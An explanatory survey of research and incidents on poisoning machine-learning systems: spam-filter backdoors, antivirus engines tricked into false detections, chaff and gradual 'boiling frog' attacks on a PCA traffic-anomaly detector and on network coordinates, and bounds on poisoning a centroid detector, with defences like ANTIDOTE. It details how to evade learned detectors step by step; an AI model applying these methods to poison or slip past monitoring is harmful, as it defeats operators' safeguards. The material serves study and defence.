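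Neither attack noticeably changed the model's precision or its recall (the share of spam it caught), partly because the researchers had put the same proportion of planted messages, also labelled as spam, into the test data. A model that had learned to reject these messages was therefore scored as correct when it did so. An operator who draws test and training data from the same stream would have the same problem. A separately curated test set would avoid it, but would reveal the attack only if it included mail resembling the rival's. The researchers also questioned how long such a set would stay current.

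They had more success comparing the scores that the old and new models gave to legitimate mail. Standard statistical tests didn't work well. With large samples, these tests found significant differences even between two models trained on clean data. With small samples, they often found none, because the sample might not include any of the rival's messages. The researchers therefore used the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. In its simplest form, for scores on a single scale, it is

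W = ∫ |F_old(t) − F_new(t)| dt

where F(t) is the fraction of messages with a score of at most t. If 1% of legitimate messages moved from a score of 0 to a score of 1 and the rest stayed put, W would be 0.01. To find out how much change was normal, the researchers measured the distance between models trained on clean data from different periods.

This test raised no alarm for ordinary updates and detected most of the poisoned models. It failed when the planted timestamp was a year in the future. A model with that backdoor behaves normally on all current mail, so a dark launch or a trial on part of the traffic would not reveal it either. The researchers concluded that operators also need to search the training data for possible backdoors.

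### Antivirus engines that copied one another

Antivirus companies receive too many suspicious files to examine each one by hand. They exchange samples, often through VirusTotal, and their automated systems may use other companies' verdicts when classifying a file, so one company's mistake can lead others to make the same one. The systems then generate new signatures and send them to customers.

Kaspersky demonstrated this publicly in early 2010. Its staff made 20 harmless files, had the company's own product flag ten of them as malicious, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times. Within ten days, according to Securelist's *On the way to better testing*, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files. Kaspersky blamed cheap product tests that used huge collections of unchecked files, in which a product looked bad if it didn't flag what its competitors flagged.

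A rival company, ESET (2010), objected that several of these vendors had flagged only one or two of the files, and that at least one had called them suspicious, not malicious. Some detections might have come from overly broad detection rules rather than copying, a possibility Kaspersky had also acknowledged. ESET still agreed that if companies add detections without checking the sample, a false alarm can spread through the industry very quickly.

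Boris Sharov, head of the Russian antivirus company Dr.Web, described a similar trial to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Dr.Web sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files and told it they were clean. Seven products flagged them at once, and a week later half of the antivirus products did, although Dr.Web had never called them malicious.

### The attacks of 2012 and 2013

Unknown attackers then used this weakness against products in service, including Kaspersky's. Over several months in 2012, the company received several dozen copies of legitimate programs with malicious code added, including the client for the gaming platform Steam. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (2015), co-founder Eugene Kaspersky wrote that the company's systems judged the altered files malicious and stored them. When the programs' owners released updates in November, Kaspersky's products flagged the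 new versions because they closely resembled the stored files.

Microsoft had a larger failure on 7 March 2013. Its antivirus product wrongly identified a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a small utility as malicious, which affected hundreds of thousands of customers. The company corrected the errors within eight hours. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, by the Microsoft researchers Jia and Batchelder (2013), traces the failure to hundreds of crafted files that had reached Microsoft's systems a day earlier.

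Their slides for the same talk, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), describe the method. Between 6 March and 12 April, someone inserted fragments of antivirus companies' detection patterns into about 300 clean files and submitted them to VirusTotal through the anonymity network Tor. Microsoft's automated system wrongly classified the files as disguised malware and generated a signature from the clean part of the code, so the signature also matched the genuine software.

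In late April the attacker switched to junk files, eventually sending about 2,000. Some of Microsoft's signatures identified a file by a short checksum, and the junk files seemed designed to share a checksum with other files. They nearly caused another false detection. Vendors also passed on two crafted files that ended up in the August test collection of AV-Test, an independent laboratory.

Batchelder and Jia thought the attacker was probably still looking for weaknesses, even though the March files had already harmed customers. They searched three months of records for signs that someone had deliberately used Microsoft's product as a weapon, and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

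Microsoft began to detect crafted clean files automatically and restricted the signatures it generated from them. It replaced the weak checksum match with a much stronger one and stopped counting other vendors' detections in its automated rules. It also began to require companies that shared samples to attest to where the samples came from.

### The accusation against Kaspersky

In August 2015 two anonymous former employees accused Kaspersky of carrying out such attacks itself. They told Reuters (*Ex-Employees Say Antivirus Giant Faked Malware to Damage Rivals*) that the company had tricked competitors into flagging clean files for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They said the targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, and that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies he believed were copying his product. By their account, engineers added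 bad code to common software and sent it anonymously to VirusTotal.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running a secret campaign to cause false detections at competitors. It said that its 2010 experiment had used only harmless files that no customer needed, that it had published the results, and that it had itself been a victim in 2012.

Two weeks later, Reuters reported on e-mails from 2009 in which Eugene Kaspersky appeared to threaten AVG. In one, he wrote of wanting to "smack them with their falses", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to 'Rub Out' Rival, E-mail Shows*. Another seemed to describe an earlier success against a competitor in China. In a second statement, Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that the e-mails might not be legitimate and that their anonymous sources had a hidden agenda.

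The accusation remains unproven. The e-mails, if genuine, suggest intent, but they do not confirm that an attack on AVG took place. The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. The method the employees described resembles the one used against Microsoft, but the 2010 experiment had made the industry's weakness public, so others could have exploited it. Sharov, who ran a competing company, also doubted the story. Avast's chief operating officer had earlier suspected malware writers who wanted some fun at the industry's expense.

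AVG's former chief technology officer told Reuters that bad samples arrived in waves, usually four times a year, for about four years. They stopped in early 2013, after the company installed special filters and improved its detection engine. Batchelder told his staff at Microsoft not to look for the culprit, because the whole industry had built its systems on trust and he wanted that fixed.

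## A backbone-network monitor: poisoning in small weekly steps

A program that watches a network for unusual traffic often has no labelled examples to learn from, unlike spam filters and antivirus engines, which learn from examples labelled by people or other programs. It builds a model of ordinary traffic from recent measurements and raises an alarm when a new measurement does not fit. Anyone who can send traffic across the network can therefore influence what the program learns to treat as ordinary. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested whether poisoning the model this way could hide a later attack, and built a detector to withstand it. Nelson's thesis describes the experiments in detail, including some that spread the poisoning over many weeks.

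### How the detector works

Their target was a detector that Lakhina, Crovella and Diot had proposed in *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (2004). The detector monitors a backbone, the network of high-capacity links that carries an internet provider's traffic between cities. A flow is all the traffic that enters the backbone at one city and leaves at another. A denial-of-service attack floods a victim with more traffic than it can handle, which makes one flow suddenly grow.

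Measuring every flow separately is too expensive for many providers, but their routers already count the total traffic on each link. Those totals mix many flows. Lakhina and colleagues showed examples in which a spike was obvious in the flow but barely visible on some of the links that carried it.

The detector gets around this by examining all the links together. Suppose two links each carry 100 units of traffic at night and 200 by day, and always rise and fall together. Plotted against each other, their readings lie on a straight line. A reading of 110 on one link and 190 on the other would be normal for each link alone, but the pair lies far from the line.

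Principal component analysis finds such lines when there are many links. Each measurement is a list of numbers y, one per link, from which the detector first subtracts each link's average. A week of these lists forms a matrix Y. The first principal component is the direction in which the measurements vary most:

v₁ = the unit vector v that maximises ‖Yv‖

Each component after the first is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. On two backbones with more than 40 links each, three or four components captured the vast majority of the variation. The leading components mostly followed the links' shared daily rhythm.

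Lakhina and colleagues treated the first four components as the normal directions. With these as the columns of a matrix P, the detector splits each new measurement into two parts:

y = PPᵀy + r

The first part is the traffic that the normal directions account for, and r is the remainder. The detector raises an alarm when ‖r‖² exceeds a threshold. Lakhina and colleagues set the threshold so that, if the assumptions of their statistical test hold, about one ordinary measurement in a thousand would cause a false alarm.

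The method worked well on recorded traffic. In one week of data from the provider Sprint, it detected all nine large anomalies that a separate analysis of the flows had found, with one false alarm in 999 ordinary measurements. When Lakhina and colleagues added large artificial spikes to the recordings, it detected 93% of them on Sprint's European network and 90% on Abilene, a backbone that mainly served American universities.

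They also noticed that a spike of a given size is harder to detect in a highly variable flow, because the normal directions tend to line up with the flows that vary most. An attacker can exploit this by making a flow more variable.

### Hiding a flood with chaff

The attacker in Nelson's account plans to send a flood across a provider's network without setting off the detector. In the week before, while the detector is collecting its training data, the attacker sends extra traffic of varying volume, which Nelson calls chaff, along the same route. The attacker could add this traffic by controlling a router in the city where the route begins, or customers' machines there. Nelson assumed that the attacker could not delay or remove other people's traffic or falsify the provider's measurements. The textbook chapter *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) adds that the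 attacker knows the provider uses this kind of detector.

Chaff works because principal component analysis measures only how traffic varies, and cannot distinguish the daily rhythm of honest users from variation that someone created on purpose. If traffic on one route varies enough, one of the directions the detector treats as normal shifts towards that route, and the detector then counts part of any later flood there as normal traffic.

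The effect is easiest to see with a single normal direction. If φ is the angle between that direction and the direction in which the flood changes the link readings, a flood of size d adds a remainder of size

d · sin φ

When the normal direction is at 90 degrees to the route, the whole flood appears in the remainder. If chaff turns the normal direction to within 30 degrees of the route, only half the flood appears there. The detector compares the square of the remainder with its threshold, so the flood's own contribution falls to a quarter.

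The attacker wants to create as much variation as possible with little extra traffic, which makes timing important. Take a link that carries 90 units half the time and 110 units the other half. The same amount of chaff has different effects depending on when the attacker sends it:

| Chaff | Quiet periods | Busy periods | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 110 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 units, at random half the time | 90 or 100 | 110 or 120 | 105 | 125 |
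| 10 units, in busy periods only | 90 | 120 | 105 | 225 |

Nelson compared three attackers who differed in what they knew. The uninformed attacker sent a fixed amount of chaff at random times. The locally informed attacker could see the traffic on the link where the route began, x(t), and sent

a(t) = (max{0, x(t) − α})^θ

Here α is usually the average traffic, and θ sets the strength of the attack. This attacker sends no chaff in quiet periods and the most when the link is busiest.

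The globally informed attacker could see every link, knew the future traffic and could add chaff anywhere. Nelson considered these powers impossible in practice and included them to find out how bad the attack could get. An approximate solution of this attacker's optimisation problem put all the chaff on the route of the planned flood, although it might seem better to poison the network's largest flow, which already dominates the normal directions, and then flood a smaller flow that shares some of its links. An attacker therefore doesn't need to see the whole network to put the chaff in the right place.

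### One week of poisoning on Abilene

The researchers tested these attacks on traffic recorded on Abilene between March and September 2004, with measurements every five minutes across 144 flows and 54 links. They trained the detector on one week in August and tested it on the next. In each test, they replaced one flow's traffic in one five-minute interval with a flood of a fixed size. Repeating this for every flow and interval gave about 290,000 simulated attacks.

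The detector missed 3.67% of the spikes when trained on clean data. This is close to a best case, because Nelson chose the two weeks in which the detector had performed best. Lakhina and colleagues had missed 10% of spikes of the same nominal size in a different week of Abilene data. Before any poisoning, the detector protected most routes well. The exceptions were the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, which lay so close to the normal directions that an attacker could have sent a large flood along them undetected without adding any chaff.

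Chaff made other routes vulnerable too. When it raised average traffic on the attacked links by 10%, the detector missed 28% of floods from the locally informed attacker and 38% from the globally informed one. The uninformed attacker did worse than both. With about 30% extra traffic, the globally informed attacker could evade detection 90% of the time, but Nelson thought that much chaff would probably attract attention.

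An earlier report on the project, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), gave somewhat lower figures, with misses rising from 4% to 24% for the same 10% increase. It also found that increasing the number of normal directions, an obvious remedy, did not protect the detector.

Changing the alarm threshold did not solve the problem either. A lower threshold catches more floods but causes more false alarms, and chaff made this trade-off worse at every setting. With 20% extra traffic from the locally informed attacker, the detector was on average only slightly better than random guessing.

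The 10% refers to the total traffic on the links, so the chaff is larger than it sounds. Flows on Abilene crossed 4.5 links on average, and each link carried about 12 flows. To add 10% to the traffic on its links, a flow of average size would have to more than double. An operator who measured flows individually might well notice, but the detector was meant for operators who measure only links.

Each result is also an average over 144 separate experiments. In each one, the attacker poisoned a single route and then flooded it, so the 28% doesn't mean that one attacker could weaken detection across the whole network.

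### The boiling frog attack

Lakhina and colleagues expected to recompute the components only occasionally, because earlier work had found them reasonably stable from week to week. Nelson assumed the detector would be retrained weekly, as in some earlier uses of the method, on the traffic that its current version had not flagged.

This should keep obvious chaff out of the training data. But an attacker who has already shifted the detector slightly can get more chaff past it the following week. Nelson called this the boiling frog attack, after the folk tale about a frog that stays in a pot because the water warms slowly.

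The attacker leaves the first week clean and adds a small amount of chaff in the second. After that, the total grows by a constant factor κ each week:

Aₜ = κ · Aₜ₋₁

Each new detector accepts most of the week's chaff and turns a little further towards the attacker's route, so the somewhat larger amount sent the next week leaves only a small remainder. In the week of the flood, the attacker stops sending chaff. This schedule suits an attacker who knows the date well in advance, such as the day of an election or the Super Bowl.

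Nelson tested schedules in which the average traffic on the attacked links grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. After three weeks, the detector missed about 50% of floods at 5% growth and more than 70% at 15%. Even at 2%, it missed more than half after ten weeks.

Cleaning the data did little to stop this. Under the three slower schedules, the detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff each week. Under the 15% schedule, it rejected considerably more in the first weeks. After about a month, the poisoned detector had learned to accept the chaff, and the rejection rate fell to the same low level even though the attacker was sending far more by then.

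An attacker with only one week needed to raise traffic by about 18% to reach the same 50% miss rate. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) describes the gradual attack as needing much less chaff in exchange for a moderately longer campaign. That is true of the weekly increase, but three rises of 5% compound to about 16%, so traffic ends up almost as high as in the one-week attack. The main advantage of the gradual attack is that the operator never sees a sudden jump.

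The multi-week tests used simulated traffic. Nelson's team modelled each Abilene flow as a combination of regular cycles, ranging from 90 minutes to a week, and added random noise and occasional anomalies. The resulting traffic had the same statistical properties from week to week. They used simulations partly because the real recordings changed so much that a detector trained on one week often performed poorly on the next, even without an attack. This would have made the effect of poisoning hard to isolate.

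Nelson also argued that stationary traffic is the easiest case for the detector, since on a real network it would have to distinguish chaff from innocent change too. If poisoning works in the easiest case, it may well work in harder ones. This is a reasonable argument that the weakness is real, but it does not show how long an attack on a real network would take. Steady traffic also helps the attacker, because each week's chaff builds on the same pattern. If the detector was unreliable on much of the real data, an operator might not have depended on it.

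Innocent events can have a similar effect. Nelson cites a 2007 study by Ringberg and colleagues in which routing outages contaminated the normal directions and significantly reduced the detector's accuracy.

### ANTIDOTE and robust statistics

The group's defence, ANTIDOTE, keeps the overall design but replaces the calculations that extreme values can easily distort. It draws on robust statistics, the study of estimates that change little when part of the data is wrong.

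The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a mean of 3 and a median of 3. If someone changes the 5 to 500, the mean jumps to 102 but the median is still 3. Measures of spread differ in the same way. The standard deviation rises from about 1.6 to 222. A robust alternative is the median absolute deviation, or MAD:

MAD = median of |xᵢ − median(x)|

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is 1 both before and after the change. In general, an attacker has to corrupt about half of the data to move the MAD arbitrarily far, and no comparable measure withstands more corruption.

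Ordinary principal component analysis looks for the directions with the greatest variance. Variance squares each reading's distance from the mean, so a few very large readings can turn a component towards them. ANTIDOTE uses PCA-GRID, a method by Croux and colleagues that looks for the directions with the greatest median absolute deviation (MAD). No formula gives these directions directly, so the program tries a grid of angles, keeps the best and searches more finely around it. It also centres the data on a type of median instead of the mean.

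The second change is a new alarm threshold. The original assumed that the remainders roughly followed a normal distribution, but the researchers found more very large remainders than such a distribution predicts. With PCA-GRID, the old formula set the threshold so low that ordinary traffic would have caused too many false alarms. ANTIDOTE fits a Laplace distribution, in which extreme values are more common, and estimates its centre and spread from the median and the MAD. An attacker therefore cannot raise the threshold much with a few huge readings either.

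On clean data, ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as the original detector. In the one-week tests, it let through about half as many floods as the original at each level of chaff. When the locally informed attacker added 5% extra traffic, ANTIDOTE was already the better detector overall, and its advantage grew as the attacker added more.

The globally informed attack, which had done the most damage to the original detector, did the least to ANTIDOTE. Nelson attributes this to the attack being nearly optimal against ordinary principal component analysis, an advantage it did not have against a different method. Random chaff was as effective as before, though it still did much less damage than the informed attacks had done to the original detector. A modest volume of random chaff can shift roughly half of the training measurements by the same amount, so a robust method has no clear majority of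 untouched data to follow.

ANTIDOTE also changed how the boiling frog attack progressed. Under the 5% and 15% schedules, the miss rate peaked after a few weeks and then fell, because ANTIDOTE rejected a growing share of the chaff. Its normal directions had moved only a little, so each larger dose stood out more clearly. The operator discarded the flagged intervals, so the next detector learned from cleaner data. Retraining therefore weakened the attack, whereas with the original detector it had strengthened the attack from week to week.

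A patient enough attacker could still gain something from slow poisoning. Under the 1% and 2% schedules, ANTIDOTE rejected a nearly constant 9% of the chaff, and its miss rate rose slowly, though it was still below 20% after ten weeks. Other researchers have proved how far gradual poisoning can move a simpler kind of detector.

The most important open question is how well ANTIDOTE would withstand an attacker who had studied it. The researchers had designed their chaff to defeat the original detector. Nelson thought it unlikely that any poisoning could make ANTIDOTE useless, because its estimates are robust, but he listed the worst-case attack as an unsolved problem. Work on spam data suggests caution, since filters that removed older poisoning attacks failed against new ones designed with those filters in mind. Nelson also expected attacks from several places at once to be more powerful,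 but he left all except the globally informed case to future work.

An operator could build a fixed test set by adding simulated floods to recorded traffic, a defence Nelson did not try. A rise in misses from 4% to 50% on one route would be hard to overlook. But the operator would have to check each route separately, because an average over 144 flows could hide the failure of one.

### The same attack on network coordinates

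At about the same time, Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues at the University of Minnesota developed a similar attack on a system that updates far more often than once a week (*The Frog-Boiling Attack*, 2009).

The target was a network coordinate system, which estimates how long messages take to travel between computers. A file-sharing program can use these estimates to find nearby sources without testing the connection to every other computer. Each computer, or node, assigns itself a position in an imaginary space, and the distance between two positions is the estimated delay. In Vivaldi, a widely studied design, nodes behave as though springs connected them. A node regularly contacts others, gets their positions and measures the actual delay. It then moves closer to the other node if the estimate was too long, or farther away if the estimate was too short.

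A dishonest node can disrupt this by reporting a false position. Zage and Nita-Rotaru had proposed a defence in 2007 in which each node keeps statistics on the reports it has accepted, such as how far other nodes' positions usually move and how large an error they report. The node ignores new reports that fall too far outside the usual range. This blocks attackers who report random positions.

Chan-Tin and colleagues evaded the defence by lying in small steps. The attacker first reports a position close to the victim's own, then shifts the reported position slightly each time the victim queries it. Every report is close enough to the previous ones to pass the filter. The victim gradually moves towards a false position far from the rest of the network.

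With 5% of the nodes hostile, the typical error in the estimated delays was 28% after two hours and 57% after 14 hours, compared with 11% without an attack. In another comparison, with 11% of the nodes hostile, small lies against the protected system caused slightly more error than random lies against an unprotected one, so the filter provided no benefit against an attacker who knew how to stay within its limits.

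The attack could also work with fairly large steps, although most of the tests used 2 milliseconds per report. In an extended version of the paper, Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues tried several step sizes with 11% of the nodes hostile. After 16 hours, steps of 10 milliseconds produced an error of about 60%, and steps of 50 or 100 milliseconds produced about 40%. The attack failed at 250 milliseconds. A node updates its position every ten seconds, so an attack in small steps took hours rather than weeks.

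The attackers could also choose where to move their victims. In one test, they made up 6% of the network and pushed 37% of the nodes in one direction and the other 57% in the opposite direction. This split the network into two groups that wrongly appeared far apart. In another test, attackers who made up 11% of the network reported positions right next to their victims' and were the victims' nearest neighbour 41% of the time. In a file-sharing network, the victims would then contact the attackers first.

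The extended paper applied the method to two stronger defences. One relied on trusted nodes, which exchanged data only with each other and used it to calibrate the other nodes' filters. In a simulation, the attack still split the network into two groups. With 20% of the nodes hostile, an average node ended up 2.2 times as far from the other group's centre as from its own group's centre. The median error hardly changed, so an operator watching only that figure would have missed the split.

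The other defence, Veracity, used witnesses instead of statistical outliers. It assigned each node seven witnesses, which measured the delay to the node and checked its claimed position. Other nodes accepted the position if at least four witnesses found an error below a fixed limit. Attackers stayed below the limit with steps of 15 milliseconds, and no check ever failed. With 15% of the nodes hostile, the distance ratio reached about 3 within three hours.

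Chan-Tin and colleagues argued that the statistical filters were weak because of how they set their limits. Delays on the internet vary widely, so a node has to use recent history to decide which reports are plausible. An attacker who supplies part of that history can gradually widen the range of reports the node accepts. Veracity had a fixed limit, but it applied that limit to each report separately and did not track how far a position had moved in total.

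None of these attacks took place on a live public service. Vuze, a popular file-sharing program, used a coordinate system based on Vivaldi, and the researchers ran their own copy of that open-source software on 200 to 600 computers in PlanetLab, a research testbed spread across the internet. They tested Veracity there too, but they tested the defence with trusted nodes only in simulation. The PlanetLab results include real delays and variation, which the simulated weeks of Abilene traffic lacked, though the researchers controlled both the attackers and the victims.

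## The centroid detector: how far limited poisoning can move a model

The boiling frog experiments measured the effect of a few attacks, and a cleverer attacker might have done more damage. For most learning systems, nobody can calculate the worst case, but the centroid detector is an exception. It describes normal behaviour by a single average, which makes it simple enough for researchers to prove how far an attacker can move that average.

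Nelson and his colleagues had built an e-mail virus detector without considering that someone might contaminate its training data. He later turned to the centroid model because it was easier to analyse than the more complicated method used in that detector. He and Anthony Joseph published a first bound in 2006. Kloft and Laskov's *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010) examined detectors that forget old data and attackers who supply only part of the new data. Their longer paper, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012), added a limit on false alarms. It also lists uses of centroid detectors, including intrusion detection, wireless sensor networks and the analysis of jet engine vibration.

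### The best place for a planted point

The detector represents each item, such as a web request, as a list of numbers, and so as a point in space. It calculates the average c of its training points and accepts a new point x if

‖x − c‖ ≤ r

The accepted region is therefore a sphere of radius r around the centre. The detector learns from each point it accepts, which moves the centre slightly, and ignores each point it rejects. The radius stays fixed, which Kloft and Laskov thought realistic because operators usually set the alarm threshold by hand, and an automatic rule for the radius would give attackers something else to poison.

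The attacker wants the detector to accept a harmful item that now lies outside the sphere. They can send new points but cannot change or delete the stored ones. Kloft and Laskov assumed that the attacker always knows where the centre is, because anyone who can watch the traffic to the protected machine can estimate it.

If a new point x has weight w in the average, the centre moves from c to c + w(x − c). A planted point has no effect if it lies outside the sphere of radius r, so the attacker's best choice is the point on the boundary in the direction of the harmful item. This moves the centre by wr. The sphere moves with its centre, so the next planted point can go slightly farther in that direction.

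Let D be the distance the centre has to move, measured in radii. If the harmful item lies four radii from the centre, the attacker needs D = 3, which puts the item on the boundary, where the detector accepts it.

### Keeping all the data

Suppose the detector starts with n legitimate points and never discards anything. The first planted point is one of n + 1 and moves the centre by 1/(n + 1) radii. The second moves it by 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i planted points, the total is

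D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Solving for i gives the least number of planted points that could be enough:

i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

With n = 1,000 and D = 3, the attacker needs about 19,086 points. Each extra radius takes nearly three times as many points as the one before, because the attacker's earlier points count in the average along with everyone else's, so each new point moves the centre less.

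This count assumes that the detector updates after every point. If it retrains in batches, all the planted points in a batch have to fit inside the same sphere, so one round of retraining can never move the centre by a full radius. Nelson showed that the best plan for T rounds is to increase the total amount of data by the same factor each time, which requires at least

n(1 − D/T)^(−T) − n

planted points. For the same example, an attacker would need about 255,000 points over four rounds, 34,400 over ten and 21,000 over 52. In three rounds the attack is impossible. A detector that retrains weekly is therefore harder to move quickly than one that updates continuously, but a patient attacker loses little by the delay.

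The number of points an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance they want to move the centroid. Nelson called this a positive result but doubted that the detector would be useful. As data accumulate, each new point moves the centroid less, even if the point is honest. If users' behaviour gradually shifted by three radii, the detector would need at least 19,086 honest points to follow it.

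### Forgetting old data

An operator can keep the detector adaptable by giving each new point a fixed weight of 1/n:

c′ = c + (x − c)/n

Kloft and Laskov called this rule average-out, because it has the same effect as replacing one point at the current centre with the new one. Each planted point on the boundary now moves the centre by 1/n radii, however many came before it. After i planted points, D = i/n, so the attacker needs nD points to move the centre by D radii. For n = 1,000 and D = 3, the attacker needs 3,000 points instead of 19,086.

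| Distance to move (radii) | Points needed if the detector keeps everything | Points needed with fixed weight 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

*All figures are for n = 1,000 and an attacker who supplies every new point.*

A larger n raises the cost of the attack in proportion, but it also makes the detector slower to follow honest change.

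Kloft and Laskov checked whether a different rule for deleting stored points would help. Deleting a random point has the same expected result as average-out. Deleting the oldest point is no safer, since the attacker knows in advance which point will be deleted.

A more promising rule deletes the stored point nearest to the new one. A planted point would then usually replace one much like itself, which should move the centre very little. To beat this rule, the attacker works out, for each stored point, where a new point would replace it and move the centre furthest in the desired direction. The attacker then plants a point at the best of these positions.

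Kloft and Laskov could not derive a formula for the long-run effect, so they simulated the attack on 100 stored points with 500 planted ones. The centre moved at a steady rate here too. When each point had only two numbers, the centre moved about as slowly as it does in a detector that keeps everything. With 100 numbers per point, it moved even faster than under average-out, because each stored point has a larger region around it in a space of many dimensions, so the attacker can take longer steps.

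### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

So far the attacker has supplied every new point, which would be rare in a system with other users. Now suppose each new point comes from the attacker with probability v and from a legitimate user otherwise, and the detector gives each new point weight 1/n.

Measure positions in radii from the original centre, in the direction of the harmful item, and let the centre now be at D. The attacker's next point goes at D + 1 and would move the centre forward by 1/n. Legitimate points are on average still at 0, so a legitimate point would move it back by D/n on average. The expected change in one step is

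[v − (1 − v)D] / n

The attacker's push stays the same, but the pull of the legitimate data grows with the distance. They balance when

D = v/(1 − v)

An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can therefore move the centre by about 0.05 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. The ceiling is 0.11 radii for a 10% share, 0.25 for 20% and 1 for 50%. Starting from zero, the expected displacement after i points of both kinds is

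[v/(1 − v)] · [1 − (1 − (1 − v)/n)^i]

With n = 1,000 and an attacker who supplies 5% of the points, the centre moves 95% of the way to its ceiling within about 3,150 points, only about 158 of them the attacker's. Sending more points after that gains the attacker almost nothing.

The ratio v/(1 − v) is also the number of planted points per legitimate one. To hold the centre 0.1 radii away from the legitimate data, the attacker must keep sending one planted point for every ten legitimate ones. Forgetting old points makes the detector easier to move, but it also lets the detector recover. If the attacker stops, each legitimate point closes 1/n of the remaining gap on average, so about 63% of the displacement disappears after n points.

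The weight 1/n affects how quickly the centre reaches the ceiling and how much it fluctuates on the way, but not the ceiling itself. Kloft and Laskov concluded that an attacker whose share is too small will fail even with unlimited effort. That is true of the average displacement, but chance can move the centre further. Their variance formula gives a standard deviation of up to about 0.024 radii when n = 1,000 and v = 5%, nearly half the ceiling, so an attacker whose target lies just beyond the ceiling might succeed by waiting for a lucky run. When n = 100,000, the value they used to check the formula by simulation, the standard deviation is at most about 0.0024 radii.

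### Rejected honest points and a cap on false alarms

The derivation assumes that the detector starts from clean data and that legitimate points are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Their mean is the original centre, and they all lie within the original sphere. It also assumes that the detector keeps learning from every legitimate point, even one that falls outside the sphere after it has moved.

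That last assumption contradicts the detector's own rule. As the sphere moves, legitimate points on the far side fall outside it and are rejected. Those points pull the centre back most strongly, so losing them speeds up the attack. With a 5% share, the sphere hardly moves and the error may be small. With a 50% share, the centre would move a full radius, and a real detector would by then be rejecting some legitimate points, so the calculated ceiling of 1 is too low.

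In their 2012 paper, Kloft and Laskov dropped this assumption and added a safeguard. The operator monitors the false alarm rate, the fraction of legitimate points that the detector rejects. If it exceeds a cap α, the operator restores the detector to its original, safe state. The expected displacement is then at most

[v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)]

The limit is 0.058 radii for a 5% share and a cap of 0.5%, compared with 0.053 under the simpler assumptions. The proof also requires the legitimate data to be symmetrical along the attacker's chosen direction, so that resetting the detector doesn't itself help the attack.

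To use the cap, an operator has to know which alarms are false. Kloft and Laskov suggested holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, and letting the detector learn from it only once there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. They warned that too low a cap would keep the detector from learning most of the time. An attacker might even cause this deliberately.

They were less hopeful about a defence by Cretu and colleagues, which trains many small models on different parts of the data and discards any point that one of them flags as abnormal. An attacker who knows the small models can send points that none of them flags.

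### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on web requests recorded over ten days at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They used a random sample of 2,950 requests, along with 69 attacks based on 20 exploits (inputs that make a vulnerable program run harmful code). The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

The attack is harder to carry out with real requests than the geometry suggests. The ideal planted point may not correspond to any possible string of bytes, so the attacker has to approximate it by joining pieces of ordinary requests. This makes the planted requests longer and easier to notice. The attacker also has to avoid causing errors on the server. One way is to put the text in the body of a type of request that normally has no body, because the server ignores the body of such requests.

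In the first test the attacker supplied all the new data, and the detector stored 250 requests and used the nearest-point rule. Because of the approximations, the attacker made roughly half as much progress as in the theory for average-out. The attacker still needed to plant only about 5 to 88 requests, or 2% to 35% of the number stored, to get an exploit accepted.

So few were enough because the exploits lay very close to the sphere. In a further analysis with 1,000 training requests, the nearest was 0.058 radii outside the boundary and the farthest was 0.179. At these distances, keeping all the old data gives almost no protection, as the first row of the table shows. The number of poisoned points an attacker needs grows exponentially with distance, but this matters only for targets much farther away than these.

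A limit on the attacker's share gave more protection. Solving D = v/(1 − v) for v gives the smallest share that can reach a target at distance D:

v = D/(1 + D)

For the 20 exploits, this critical share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. Kloft and Laskov then simulated attacks on an average-out detector for the two extremes. The farthest exploit targeted Microsoft's IIS web server and had a predicted critical share of 15.2%. The attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. The nearest exploit targeted a program called WebAdmin and had a predicted critical share of 5.5%. That attack succeeded with 6% of the traffic and failed with 4.5%.

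These are close matches, but all the legitimate requests came from one fixed sample. The tests therefore support the formula when legitimate traffic is steady, as the theory assumes, but give no evidence about a site whose traffic changes.

To reach the critical share on a site with a million legitimate requests a day, an attacker would have to send between 58,000 and 179,000 planted requests a day. On a site with a thousand legitimate requests a day, between 58 and 179 would be enough.

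### The same ratio in an older theorem

The ratio v/(1 − v) also follows from a limit that Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993). For a learner to guarantee an error rate of ε, the attacker's share of the examples can be at most ε/(1 + ε). So when the attacker supplies a share v, no learner can guarantee an error rate below v/(1 − v), which is about 5.3% for a 5% share.

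Their proof uses two possible rules that disagree only about a rare kind of example, which makes up a fraction ε of the honest data. For instance, one rule might label a certain kind of message as spam and the other as legitimate. Honest examples of this kind, with the correct label, make up (1 − v)ε of what the learner sees. The attacker adds examples of the same kind with the opposite label, which make up v. When

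v = (1 − v)ε

the learner sees both labels equally often and cannot tell which rule is true. It has to guess, and a wrong guess gives an error rate of ε. More data would not help, because the proportions stay the same.

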